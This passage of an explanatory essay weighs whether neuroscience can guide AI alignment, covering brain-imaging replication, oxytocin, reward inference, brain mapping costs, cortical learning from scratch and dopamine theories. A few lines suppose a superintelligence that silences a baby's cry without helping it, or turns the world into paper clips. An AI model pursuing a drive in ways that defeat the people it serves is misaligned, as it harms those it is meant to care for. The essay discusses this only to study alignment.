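Tamas Spisak and colleagues (2023) replied that methods that combine information from the whole brain can give repeatable results with 75 to 500 people, at least for some traits. The kidney-donor study that AE Studio cites also compares different people's brains, with about 25 in each group. Choosing unusual people can make a real difference larger and so easier to detect, but the size of that difference is still very uncertain with groups this small.

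Research teams can reach different conclusions even from the same set of scans. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a part of the frontal cortex rises with the amount a person could win. No two teams analysed the data the same way. On one hypothesis 84% of teams reported a significant effect, and on three others about 6% did. Teams disagreed more on the remaining five, where between 21% and 37% reported an effect.

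These figures make the teams' disagreement look larger than it was. Their maps of brain activity were often similar before they applied a cut-off for significance, and much of the disagreement came from turning similar maps into yes-or-no answers. Pooling the maps also revealed effects that many teams had missed on their own.

The failed claim most relevant to alignment may be that oxytocin, a hormone made in the hypothalamus, increases trust. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray before a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. Thirteen of the 29 men who received oxytocin handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who received a placebo. An engineer might reasonably have concluded that a single chemical signal controls much of human trust.

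Later experiments on oxytocin and trust gave mixed results, and in 2015 Gideon Nave and colleagues found that the combined effect across replications was not reliably different from zero. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, published a much larger replication, with 677 participants, that found no effect on trust under conditions like those of the first study. The team found a hint of an effect among less trusting people who had no contact with their partner, but only by searching the data afterwards. Oxytocin may still matter in social life, since it is unclear how much of a nasal spray reaches the brain.

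### What has held up better

These problems mostly affect studies of small differences between people. Marek and colleagues point out that studies of large effects within each person can succeed with few participants. For example, moving a finger activates the motor cortex so reliably that a scanner can show it in almost anyone. Some laboratories therefore scan a handful of people for many hours each.

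Wiring maps have also held up fairly well. Philipp Schlegel and colleagues (2024) compared maps from two female fruit flies and found that strong connections in one brain were usually present in the other. But they couldn't reliably find about a third of the cell types that earlier researchers had proposed.

Experiments that switch neurons on or off provide better evidence about causes than scans do, but animal studies can still be unreliable. Katherine Button and colleagues (2013) estimated that typical studies of rats and mice in mazes had an 18% to 31% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size.

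The replication failures therefore affect the argument that overlap makes people kinder more than they affect Byrnes's plan. That argument relies more on comparisons between small groups of people, while Byrnes's plan relies mainly on circuits that researchers can manipulate in animals.

### Inferring what the brain tries to achieve

Mineault and colleagues want to infer the brain's loss and reward functions, and their roadmap considers several methods for doing so. A loss function is a score that a learning system adjusts itself to minimize. If researchers knew the human versions, they could give an AI the desirable parts and leave out drives towards aggression or power.

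The first method compares brains with artificial networks. Researchers train networks on different objectives, show the networks and an animal the same pictures, and see which network's activity best predicts the activity of the animal's neurons. They then treat that network's objective as a guess at the animal's own.

Mineault and colleagues doubt that comparing networks with brain activity can yet identify the right objective. They cite a study of people listening to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word matched the listeners' brain activity well, but so did one trained to translate German into English. The listeners spoke only English, so a good match doesn't show that a brain and a network have the same objective. Scores on Brain-Score, a public benchmark for such comparisons, had also barely improved in six years.

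Another method works backwards from dopamine. If dopamine neurons report reward prediction errors, which neuroscientists now dispute, researchers can rearrange the formula for temporal-difference learning to find the reward:

reward = error + V(old situation) − γ × V(new situation)

Suppose a rat's dopamine neurons signal an error of 0.3 when another rat approaches, γ is 1, and the new situation has a value of 0.5. If the old situation had a value of 0.6, the reward was 0.4. If its value was 0.9, the reward was 0.7. The dopamine recording is the same in both cases, so researchers can't infer the reward without also knowing what the rat expected. Mineault and colleagues add that dopamine neurons differ from one another and that their signals depend on the animal's internal state.

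Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers rewards from behaviour, but many rewards can explain the same choice. A man who walks past a bakery every morning may dislike bread, be on a diet or be late for work. The method also assumes that people choose fairly rationally, and it works best when there are few possible situations. Mineault and colleagues suggest combining it with brain recordings to narrow down the explanations.

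All of these methods would need experiments on things people and animals care about in everyday life. Most human studies of reward use simple laboratory tasks, such as choosing between two slot machines, which reveal little about affection or parental care. The roadmap also calls for tests that better distinguish between possible objectives, and for maps of the connections that carry information to dopamine neurons.

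The reward a person gets from an outcome also varies. It changes with age, and many rewards shrink as a person gets more of them. Water, for example, becomes less rewarding as someone stops being thirsty. Mineault and colleagues think a similar limit could stop an AI from turning the world into paper clips. But they note that food never becomes completely unrewarding, perhaps because the body can store fat. An AI can store money without limit, so engineers who copied the wrong kind of drive would lose this protection.

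### Training AI on brain recordings

Another proposal is to train AI directly on brain activity instead of searching for a reward function. Companies already train models on people's answers and preferences, but these show only the outcome of a decision. Mineault and colleagues hope that brain recordings could also teach a model something about how people make their decisions. For instance, if Helen praises Maya's talk, a recording of Helen's brain activity might help show whether she means it.

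Some evidence suggests that training AI models on brain data can improve them. In one experiment, researchers adjusted speech models to match brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models got better at tasks that depend on meaning. But another group trained language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the second group may have had too little data, and say they knew of no clear success directly relevant to safety.

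Proponents of this view recommend recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds, because brain signals are noisy. One project has scanned people while they watched about 50 hours of the television series *Friends*.

Mineault and colleagues object mainly that asking people is cheaper than recording their brains. They compare methods by how much information each provides per second, taking 10 bits per second as a benchmark for human behaviour. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, while the best results they found were about 13 for electrodes in people and about 7 for functional MRI. They want evidence that recordings offer something behaviour doesn't before anyone pays for a large project.

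Hidden thoughts are the best candidate, but they are hard to label. To teach a model which brain activity accompanies sincere praise, researchers need examples where they already know the speaker was sincere. The recordings would also include people's prejudices, so engineers would still have to choose what to copy.

### Comparing steering circuits across species

Marblestone, a co-author of the roadmap, proposes in Asterisk comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. Prairie voles, for example, form lasting pairs, while the otherwise similar meadow voles mostly don't, so a difference between their circuits is a promising place to look for the source of the bond. The aim would be to learn how evolution makes a brain social, without copying the brain exactly.

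He thinks this could turn a suggestion by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton into a research programme. Hinton finds hope in maternal instinct, which lets a baby strongly influence a far more intelligent adult. Researchers could look for the circuits that make a baby's cry hard to ignore and ask what those circuits train the parent to want.

Marblestone's caution that such knowledge might not carry over to a superintelligence applies here too. One possible reason is that a superintelligence would have many more options than a parent. A parent who wants a baby to stop crying usually has to feed or comfort it, but a superintelligence might find a way to stop the sound, or stop hearing it, without helping the baby.

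He also calls testing Byrnes's theory without a more unified map of the brain "something of a fishing expedition". He expects the work to require several very large mapping projects and to take more than a few years to produce results.

### Progress in brain mapping

Scientists have made rapid progress since the roadmap appeared. In September 2026 they published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images for the map. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the result as the largest brain map to date.

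The fly map also illustrates the kind of comparison Marblestone wants. Males and females share about 95% of their brain cells. The other 5% differ enough that they might drive behaviours such as courtship and egg-laying. The comparison narrows the search to those cells, though researchers still have to switch them on and off to find out what they do.

Scientists have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. One is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. According to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the team first recorded 76,000 cells while the mouse watched video clips, so they could compare wiring with activity. The work took more than seven years and involved 150 scientists, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. The mapped tissue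 also lies outside the hypothalamus and brainstem, the regions Marblestone most wants to examine.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so at $100 each a complete map would cost about $7 billion. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites a similar Wellcome Trust projection of $10 billion and 15 years.

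| Brain or tissue | Size | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Male fruit fly, complete | 166,700 neurons | A year of imaging with seven microscopes |
| Mouse cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 200,000 cells | More than seven years |
| Whole mouse (projection) | 70 million neurons | About 15 years and $10 billion |
| Whole human (projection) | 86 billion neurons | $20–59 trillion with electron microscopy |

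Most of the cost of mapping a brain comes from people correcting the mistakes software makes when tracing neurons. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, estimates that this proofreading would take 7 to 15 years for a mouse brain and account for more than 95% of the cost. It wants to make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which would work like a barcode and let software recognise scattered pieces of the same cell.

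Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that a mouse map might cost only $7 million, after $10 million of initial investment, if barcodes made human proofreading unnecessary. They even consider a human map possible within ten years for under $1 billion. These figures depend on technology that has yet to work at that scale. One of the roadmap's authors is from the non-profit E11 Bio. *E11 Bio*, published by Marblestone's organisation, Convergent Research, shows that the organisation supports the non-profit.

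A wiring map also leaves out much of what a brain does. Most maps lack the molecular details that help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. They expect recording to lag behind mapping for the foreseeable future, and warn that passively recording activity is often not enough to determine how a circuit works.

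Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on a computer chip that ran early video games. They had a complete wiring diagram and could record the whole chip, but the methods didn't reveal how it processed information. When they disabled transistors one at a time, losing some of them stopped only Donkey Kong from starting. These transistors performed general operations that the other games didn't need in the same way, so it would have been a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Brains differ from chips, but the example shows that even with complete data, researchers need good hypotheses to make sense of it.

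### The cost of waiting

AI development may not leave enough time to measure the brain first. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. They estimate that AI computing power doubles every 6 to 10 months. At these rates, over five years the number of neurons recorded at once would grow about 2-fold with electrodes and 9-fold with imaging, while AI computing power would grow between 64-fold and 1,000-fold.

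Neuroscience can advance more slowly than computing power, as long as it answers the relevant questions before engineers settle on a design. Better AI should help by tracing neurons faster, and Mineault and colleagues think enough funding could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years. Even so, the projects they recommend for the next seven years include recording animals in natural settings and simulating a mouse's cortex with simplified neurons, and a programmer couldn't learn from either one alone what reward function makes people kind.

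Companies will choose reward functions with or without better knowledge of the brain. A developer who rejects every brain-based idea until the evidence is secure may use something worse. Engineers can test some ideas on AI systems without waiting for that evidence, as AE Studio has done with self-other overlap. Byrnes's theory can also be useful before anyone confirms it, because it gives researchers mapping the brain specific circuits to look for.

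Measuring first makes a proposal less vulnerable to any single revision in neuroscience, because its supporters haven't yet committed to a particular account of kindness. But they must still assume that the data will identify what makes people care about each other, and that the answer will arrive in time to use. Marblestone adds that studying the brain circuits involved could help people with addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder or depression. That is a good reason to fund the research even if it comes too late for AI, but it doesn't make either assumption more likely.

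## Does the cortex start without useful content?

Neuroscientists can use existing evidence to partly test the claim that the cortex contains nothing useful until it learns, even without complete brain maps. Byrnes's theory and shard theory both use this claim to explain why genes can't attach a drive directly to an idea such as friendship.

### What the claim allows

Byrnes defends the claim in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*. He compares a part of the brain that learns from scratch to a blank flash drive and to the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. An animal can't benefit from the ability to recall memories until it has some.

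The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is narrower than the blank-slate view, and it allows for a lot of inborn detail in how the cortex learns. Byrnes says the cortex could run 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and still learn from scratch.

Behaviour can be innate even if the cortex has to learn it. In Byrnes's made-up example, a bird's brainstem can innately recognise a good song but can't produce one. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, and any other bird whose brainstem recognises the same songs as good would learn a similar song.

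Byrnes also believes in cortical uniformity, which holds that every part of the cortex runs a more or less similar algorithm. Hardly anyone takes the uniformity literally. The cortex has three layers in some places and six or more in others, and one study distinguished 180 areas. Even Jeff Hawkins, whom people often associate with the literal version, says that regions vary but have a huge amount in common. Byrnes regards the differences as different settings of one algorithm, partly because three-layer cortex shades gradually into six-layer cortex, whereas nobody could gradually turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles and have a useful program at every step.

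If uniformity is roughly true, it supports learning from scratch. The adult cortex handles vision, language and planning. If one algorithm does all of this, the differences between areas must come largely from what each has learned. But learning from scratch doesn't require uniformity, as the example of 50,000 algorithms shows.

### What newborns can do

If the cortex has no useful content at first, anything a newborn does well must come from other parts of the brain or from learning in the womb. *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (Blumberg and Adolph, 2023) argues that the brainstem produces newborns' movements and that the cortex can't yet control them.

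Much of the evidence cited for the claim that the cortex starts without useful content comes from electrically stimulating the motor cortex, which moves an adult animal's limbs. In rats, this stimulation starts to produce simple movements only about 25 days after birth, although the motor cortex has been connected to the spinal cord for weeks by then. In kittens less than 60 days old, it produces movement at only 5% of the sites tested, compared with about 67% by three months. By contrast, stimulating the superior colliculus, in the brainstem, moves a two-day-old kitten's eyes, neck and limbs.

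Researchers can't do these experiments on babies, but strokes provide similar evidence. A stroke in an adult's cortex often causes immediate paralysis. A baby who has a similar stroke around birth shows no detectable movement problem at first, and the disability typically appears at least six months later. Blumberg and Adolph conclude that the human cortex begins to control movement between three and six months of age.

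The cortex is active before it can control anything. In young rats, neurons in the motor cortex fire just after a movement, in response to the feeling of it. These movements include hundreds of thousands of small twitches a day during sleep. By the time the cortex can control anything, it has already had a lot to learn from. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds.

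The review *More Than a Small Brain* suggests that control might begin so late because movements from immature brain structures could interfere with behaviour that already works. This would make sense whether the cortex's early output were useless or only unreliable.

Other researchers think the cortex contributes earlier. Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, propose that its influence is weak at first and gradually strengthens. Richard Aslin and colleagues suggest that the cortex and the older structures work together. In *Infant action and cognition*, a reply to both groups, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) distinguish two issues in the dispute: which parts of the brain produce infants' behaviour, and whether infants share adults' "core knowledge" of things like number.

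Even if Blumberg and Adolph are right that the newborn cortex can't control movement, it could still contain something useful. But their argument weakens the main evidence for inborn content, because psychologists infer what newborns know from how they move. For instance, a newborn may recognise faces with a network that includes the superior colliculus, so an interest in faces doesn't show that the cortex already represents them.

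Some abilities reported in newborns may not exist. Many books say newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but Byrnes notes that newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

### Rewired and randomly wired brains

Experiments on ferrets suggest that cortical tissue is flexible. If surgeons remove the relay that normally supplies a ferret's auditory cortex, nerve fibres that carry visual signals can connect to it instead. But flexible cortex could still have inborn content, which new input might replace or bypass. *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert, 2024) describes the ferret result as a takeover of underused tissue. On that reading, the result reveals little about how the region would have developed without surgery.

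Byrnes also has a less familiar argument, which starts from pattern separation. In several parts of the brain, tiny neurons called granule cells each combine a few incoming signals, which gives the next neurons many more combinations to learn from. Byrnes thinks each granule cell connects to a random selection of nearby inputs. His evidence is that genetically identical fruit flies differ in how the equivalent cells connect. In addition, the human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, so the genome's 6 billion bits amount to roughly an eighth of a bit for each.

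If each granule cell connects to 4 of its 10 nearest inputs, there are 210 possible combinations, so genes can't prepare the next neuron for what a particular granule cell will respond to. The neuron has to learn this, however useful inborn knowledge would have been.

A neuroscientist who comments as "Jan" accepted this argument for the cerebellum but doubted it for the cortex. The cortex's sensory and motor areas are laid out as orderly maps, so neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. If a cell's 10 possible inputs all carry nearly the same signal, it hardly matters which 4 it receives, and genes could set up the next connection in advance. The argument is strongest for the cerebellum, which probably matters least for alignment. Byrnes himself points out that people can live independently and hold a job without a cerebellum.

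### Why Byrnes is confident

Byrnes's confidence rests mostly on how much the hypothesis explains. He has spent years assuming it is true and trying to explain facts about psychology and the brain on that basis. He argues that a false assumption this restrictive should have led him to a dead end, but he keeps finding explanations he considers elegant.

This is reasonable evidence, because a theory that rules out many explanations has more chances to fail. But Byrnes judges his own explanations, and nobody has tested many of them directly. A theory in which the cortex has some inborn knowledge might explain the same facts equally well.

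Byrnes finds it hard to say what most neuroscientists think, because few of them discuss the question. When he asked a veteran of the field for an up-to-date reference, the veteran suggested a book from 25 years earlier. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly supports the view that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides to disagree.

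### Fish that grew up without brain activity

Dániel Barabási, André Ferreira Castro and Florian Engert make the most direct challenge in a Nature Reviews Neuroscience article, which Barabási summarises in Harvard MCB's *Innate or Earned?* They argue that genes specify most circuits, including nearly everything an animal needs for daily survival. In their view, rapid learning is powerful but rare, and the constant small changes in the brain mainly keep existing circuits stable. They partly blame the AI field's talk of "learning from scratch" for the impression that brains learn everything.

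The main experiment by Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert used young zebrafish, which turn to follow moving stripes. In nature this probably helps them hold their position in a stream. The researchers kept the fish in a drug that blocks the electrical spikes of neurons, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day. They then washed out the drug, let the fish recover in the dark, and tested how often they turned the right way.

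| Time since the drug was washed out | Correct turns (median) |
|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 55% |
| 2 hours | 75% |
| 6 hours | 89% |
| 24 hours | 93% |
| Fish raised normally | 96% |

The fish's slow improvement probably came from the drug wearing off rather than from learning. Guessing would give 50%, so their scores alone could also mean that they learned the skill within a day. But Barabási and colleagues recorded from the fish's brains and found that neurons were selective for the right direction as soon as they began to respond to the stripes. Gradual learning would have made them selective only later. Fish that had spent just one hour in the drug also needed time to recover. However, the fish that had grown up in it never swam even half as often as normal fish.

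This is good evidence of useful inborn content, but not in the cortex. The researchers recorded from the hindbrain, the tectum and a neighbouring region. The tectum is the fish's version of the superior colliculus, which Byrnes places in the Steering Subsystem, so he would expect it to work without learning. *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* (Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the tectum's basic pattern of connections emerges without input from the eyes, but that visual experience still affects the details.

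Engert went further in an interview with IFLScience, saying, "In no animal, anything critical needs to be learned." He made a partial exception for people, who depend on a lot of acquired knowledge because language is central to their lives. He also said vertebrate brains are wired partly at random, which is close to what Byrnes assumes about granule cells.

### Vision before the eyes open

Evidence from the visual cortex is harder for Byrnes to dismiss. Many neurons there respond to edges at a particular angle. Jan pointed out that they do so even when researchers have kept an animal's eyelids closed so that it has never seen anything. Barabási and colleagues cite a similar result from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who kept both of a kitten's eyes from opening and found its visual cortex surprisingly normal. Closing only one eye does much more damage, apparently because the open eye's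 connections take over.

An edge detector is useful content, or nearly so, because almost everything an animal does with its eyes depends on finding edges. Byrnes asked whether the result would hold without retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before an animal can see. Jan answered that blocking the waves substantially disrupts the cortex. Mice with less orderly waves can't follow moving stripes.

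The cortex may therefore learn about edges before the eyes open, from activity that works like practice data. Byrnes counts this as learning from scratch, because his definition doesn't require learning to start at birth. This keeps his claim consistent with such early learning but makes it less restrictive. If genes can shape the practice data, they can give a cortex useful knowledge before the animal has any experience of the world. They might do this for edges, which look much the same to every animal, but it is hard to see how a cortex could learn what a friend is from waves in the retina.

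Researchers could settle the question by silencing a mammal's whole brain throughout its development and then testing its cortex, as they did with the fish's tectum. They haven't been able to, because mammals whose brains are silenced this way die at birth.

### Firing patterns in brain organoids

van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues, writing in Nature Neuroscience, studied brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. An organoid has no eyes, ears or body, yet neurons in human and mouse organoids fired in structured sequences. The researchers found similar sequences in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not when they separated neurons from one another and grew them in a dish. They concluded that the sequences depend on an architecture that forms during development, not on experience.

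UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025) presents the finding as evidence of instructions "for understanding the world", but the researchers found only ordered activity in the tissue, some of which was cortex or resembled it. They didn't show that this activity represents anything or would help an animal.

An artificial network can have the same kind of order without any knowledge. Byrnes mentions GPT-3, an early language model with 96 layers. Activity passes through them from the first to the last, even before training, when the model's output is nonsense. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has compared the brain's inborn patterns to a "dictionary of nonsense words" that acquire meaning when experience matches them to events. Byrnes accepts this comparison because the words mean nothing until the animal learns.

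### Useless output from a prepared brain

The genome can't list every connection in the brain, so it has to encode compact rules for wiring one. Zador calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck". Byrnes complains that Zador treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might be very different from the brainstem. The bottleneck also doesn't settle whether the cortex starts with useful content, since compact rules might produce either a cortex that has such content or one that is only good at learning.

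There is a third possibility, in which the cortex's output is useless at first but its connections already prepare it for particular lessons. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, produced something like this in small artificial networks:

1. They let every network in a population practise a task.
2. They selected the networks that did best after practice.
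3. They gave the next generation slightly altered copies of those networks' connections as they had been before practice.

Evolution in this experiment therefore rewarded the ability to learn, and no network inherited what its parent had learned.

After 2,000 generations of evolution, a network that had not yet practised could balance a pole for about 5 time steps, no better than an untrained network, which managed 7. A fully trained network reached the maximum of 1,000. In another task, the networks had to learn the attributes of things such as birds and fish. This took 1,597 rounds of training without evolution and 148 after 4,000 generations. The evidence is incomplete, according to the journal eLife's assessment. The networks are also far simpler than a cortex.

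The result still shows that a network's early output can be useless even when its initial circuits aren't random. People often treat these two properties as one. The evolved networks learn from scratch as Byrnes defines it, because their early output is useless. But they don't match Pope and Turner's assumption, in shard theory, that the cortex's detailed circuits start out random. If the human cortex is like these networks, it fits Byrnes's definition, and shard theory's assumption is wrong. Evolution could then have made it easy for children to learn to care about their families, for example, without giving a newborn any concept of a family.

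### Byrnes's exchange with Jan

In the comments on Byrnes's post, Jan asked why evolution wouldn't give the cortex a head start on things like edges, which have been around for as long as eyes have. He also thought learning everything from nothing would take too long. Byrnes replied that image-recognition networks start with random connections and still learn quickly because of their design.

Jan agreed that genetic information could be in the design rather than the starting connections, but he pointed out that this distinction might mean little. A learning rule could begin by setting every connection to its adult value. A brain with that rule would technically learn from scratch, but it would know nearly everything after one step.

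He also asked when a brain is "initialised". Candidates included the moment when the first synapses form, when the senses begin to send signals, birth, and "After college graduation?" An engineer sets a network's starting connections before training it. A brain is already active, and changing because of that activity, while its neurons are still growing and connecting, so there may be no moment when construction ends and learning begins.

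Byrnes suggested asking instead whether a program that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, might look like an algorithm that learns from scratch. Jan thought it might, and he doubted that whatever evolution put in the cortex was strictly necessary. But he remained unconvinced that the starting connections of a real cortex contain no genetic information.

Byrnes's warning about AI depends only on the part they agreed on, because the warning concerns what engineers could build. His plan to copy human social drives depends more on what they still disputed.

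### If the cortex already represented people

None of this evidence shows that the cortex has an inborn representation of a face or a person. If researchers found one in the same place in every newborn, Byrnes's claim that innate circuits cannot find the relevant concept in the cortex would fail, because genes could connect a drive directly to the neurons that represent people. Maya would still need something like Thought Assessors to feel ashamed of a wrong sign in an equation, but perhaps not to be moved by the sight of Helen's face.

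If the cortex contains an inborn representation of people, shard theory would lose its assumption that cortical circuits start out random, and Turner's argument about learned concepts wouldn't apply to that representation. Rewards could still turn the concept into a value, as in shard theory's juice example. An inborn representation of people isn't the same as caring about them, since a con man also needs to recognise people.

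An intermediate case is also possible. In Asterisk, Marblestone recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions, each of which might train a different part of the cortex. An area could then start with no knowledge of people but reliably learn about them, and genes could make use of this if the area's location were predictable enough.

An inborn representation would make it harder to align an AI by copying the brain's reward function, because the same rewards can produce different values in learners that start out differently. Suppose a baby sees its mother's face and a toy whenever it is fed. Each feed delivers a reward of 1, and the value of each object rises by:

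change in value = 0.1 × reward × activity of the object's representation

If the cortex starts with no concept of the face or the toy and comes to represent both equally, each might have an activity of 0.5, and after 10 feeds each would have a value of 0.5. If an inborn representation makes the face stand out, with an activity of 0.9 against 0.1 for the toy, their values would be 0.9 and 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how engineers could copy the reward exactly and still get an AI that cares as much about toys as about people. To avoid this, they would also have to copy the starting representation or find another way to direct the AI's attention to people.

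Engineers who don't need to copy the brain exactly might find alignment easier. If evolution built a concept of other people into a known place and attached drives to it, engineers could try to do the same. They would know from the start where the concept was, but they would also have to make sure it still meant "people" after the AI had learned much more about the world.

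## Does dopamine carry a reward prediction error?

Byrnes's theory and shard theory both need something that changes the brain after good and bad events, whatever the cortex contains at birth. The usual candidate is dopamine. Since the 1990s, most neuroscientists who study it have thought that dopamine neurons signal how far a reward exceeds or falls short of what the animal expected, but several laboratories now dispute this.

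### The classic account

Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys while the animals learned that a flash of light came before a bit of apple or juice. At first the neurons fired more when the reward arrived. After training they fired at the light instead, and their activity dipped if the reward did not arrive. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that the errors in temporal-difference learning behave the same way.

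In that algorithm, the error is the reward plus any change in expected future reward. The learner corrects its earlier estimate by a fraction of this error:

increase in the earlier estimate = α × error

The fraction α is the learning rate. In the simplest case, a tone comes just before a reward and nothing of interest follows, so the error is the reward minus the tone's value. Suppose the reward is 1 and α is 0.1. On the first pairing the error is 1, and the tone's value rises from 0 to 0.1. On the second the error is 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. After n pairings:

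value = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The value is therefore 0.47 after 6 pairings and 0.995 after 50. If the reward then does not arrive, the error is −0.995, which corresponds to the dip in the firing of the monkeys' neurons.

This calculation does not depend on the time between pairings. A mouse that gets 50 pairings in an hour should learn about twice as much as a mouse that gets 6.

### Rewards ten minutes apart

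Burke, Taylor and colleagues tested this with thirsty mice in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026). A quarter-second tone came shortly before a drop of sugar water, and mice that had learned the connection licked before the drop arrived. One group had 50 trials a day, a minute apart, and another had 6, ten minutes apart, so both trained for about an hour a day.

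The mice with one-minute waits took 94 trials to learn, and those with ten-minute waits took 8.8. Burke and colleagues then tried other waits:

| Wait between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 1.8 |
| 1 minute | 94 | 1.9 |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 3.6 |

For waits of up to ten minutes between rewards, the differences in training time were small enough to be chance. The amount the mice learned from each pairing was proportional to the wait, so removing nine out of ten pairings did not slow their learning. In the formula, the learning rate seems to rise with the wait. Sixty pairings with a learning rate of 0.01 give a value of 0.45, and six pairings with a rate of 0.1 give almost the same value. The rule failed at one hour, where it predicted that mice would learn in 1.3 trials.

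Further experiments ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, still learned slowly, so fullness or boredom didn't explain the slow learning. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't significantly speed up their learning. When trials were ten minutes apart, playing extra tones during the waits didn't impair learning, and giving extra drops of chocolate milk made little difference. If all rewards counted alike, these mice should have needed about 27 trials to learn, but they needed 12. The time between rewards of the same kind therefore seems to matter most.

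In a further test, the tone played every minute, but sugar water followed only half of the tones. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as mice rewarded after every tone, so withholding half of the rewards roughly doubled how much the mice learned from each one.

These results refute a fixed learning rate, but they don't show that dopamine signals something other than an error. The classic account could still hold if the learning rate depends on the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues tested this version, and it approximately fitted the mice's behaviour, though it still required more training at longer waits. They object that temporal-difference learning doesn't explain why the rate should change in this way.

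Another of their findings bears more directly on what dopamine signals. In the mice that got half of the rewards, the tone began to trigger dopamine after about 25 unrewarded trials, but dopamine began to dip at the missing reward only after about 107. In the classic account, dopamine should dip at a missing reward as soon as the tone has gained value.

### Learning by looking back

Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, whose laboratory ran these experiments, thinks animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, which presents his laboratory's case, gives the example of someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant. They can think back, blame the restaurant and avoid it in future without having predicted how the meal would make them feel.

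Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, turned this idea into a model called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), which stands for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It works roughly like this:

1. Something meaningful happens, such as the arrival of sugar water. Some events are innately meaningful.
2. The animal checks its fading memory of recent events for cues that came shortly before.
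3. It compares how often a cue comes before the reward with how often the cue would be there by chance. A tone that sounds all day comes before every reward but earns no credit.
4. It converts this backward-looking association into a prediction of how often the reward follows the cue.
5. It combines the two associations and subtracts whatever other cues already explain. Dopamine signals the result, which indicates whether the current event is worth explaining.
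6. Once a cue's result is large enough, the cue becomes meaningful too, and the animal starts to look for what causes the cue.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule:

chance that reward follows cue = chance that cue preceded reward × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues)

Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones in a day and gets 10 rewards, each just after a tone. A tone preceded every reward, so the first term is 1. The ratio of the reward rate to the tone rate is 10 ÷ 100, so the chance that a reward follows a tone is 0.1.

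This also explains why animals learn more from each reward when rewards are rare. The two terms on the right must cover the same past period, or the result will be wrong whenever the world changes. The animal can update the rates continuously, but the first term only when a reward arrives, so if rewards become ten times rarer, each one must change that term ten times as much.

Jeong and colleagues ran 11 tests for which ANCCR and the classic account predict different results. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for the classic account was strongest. In one test, mice that had never tasted sugar water received drops of it at random times. On the classic account, the first drops should produce the largest errors, because the mice don't yet expect them. But the dopamine response grew as the drops continued, although the mice licked eagerly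 from the start.

In another test, the researchers stopped giving sugar water after the cue. The mice soon stopped licking, but the cue kept triggering dopamine. The researchers also trained mice with one cue, then a second cue, then a reward, while suppressing dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. In the classic account, the first cue gains its value through the second, so this should have prevented the mice from learning about the first cue, but every mouse still learned.

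The results fitted ANCCR in all 11 tests, but Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only conventional versions of the classic account. Temporal-difference learning requires the animal to divide its experience into situations, and theorists can choose how to divide it in endlessly many ways. Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme, told The Transmitter in *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* that his team had repeated the tests and could explain most of the data with prediction errors. He thinks the experiments refute one version of the account but are far from refuting all of them.

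### Extra water, with and without a warning

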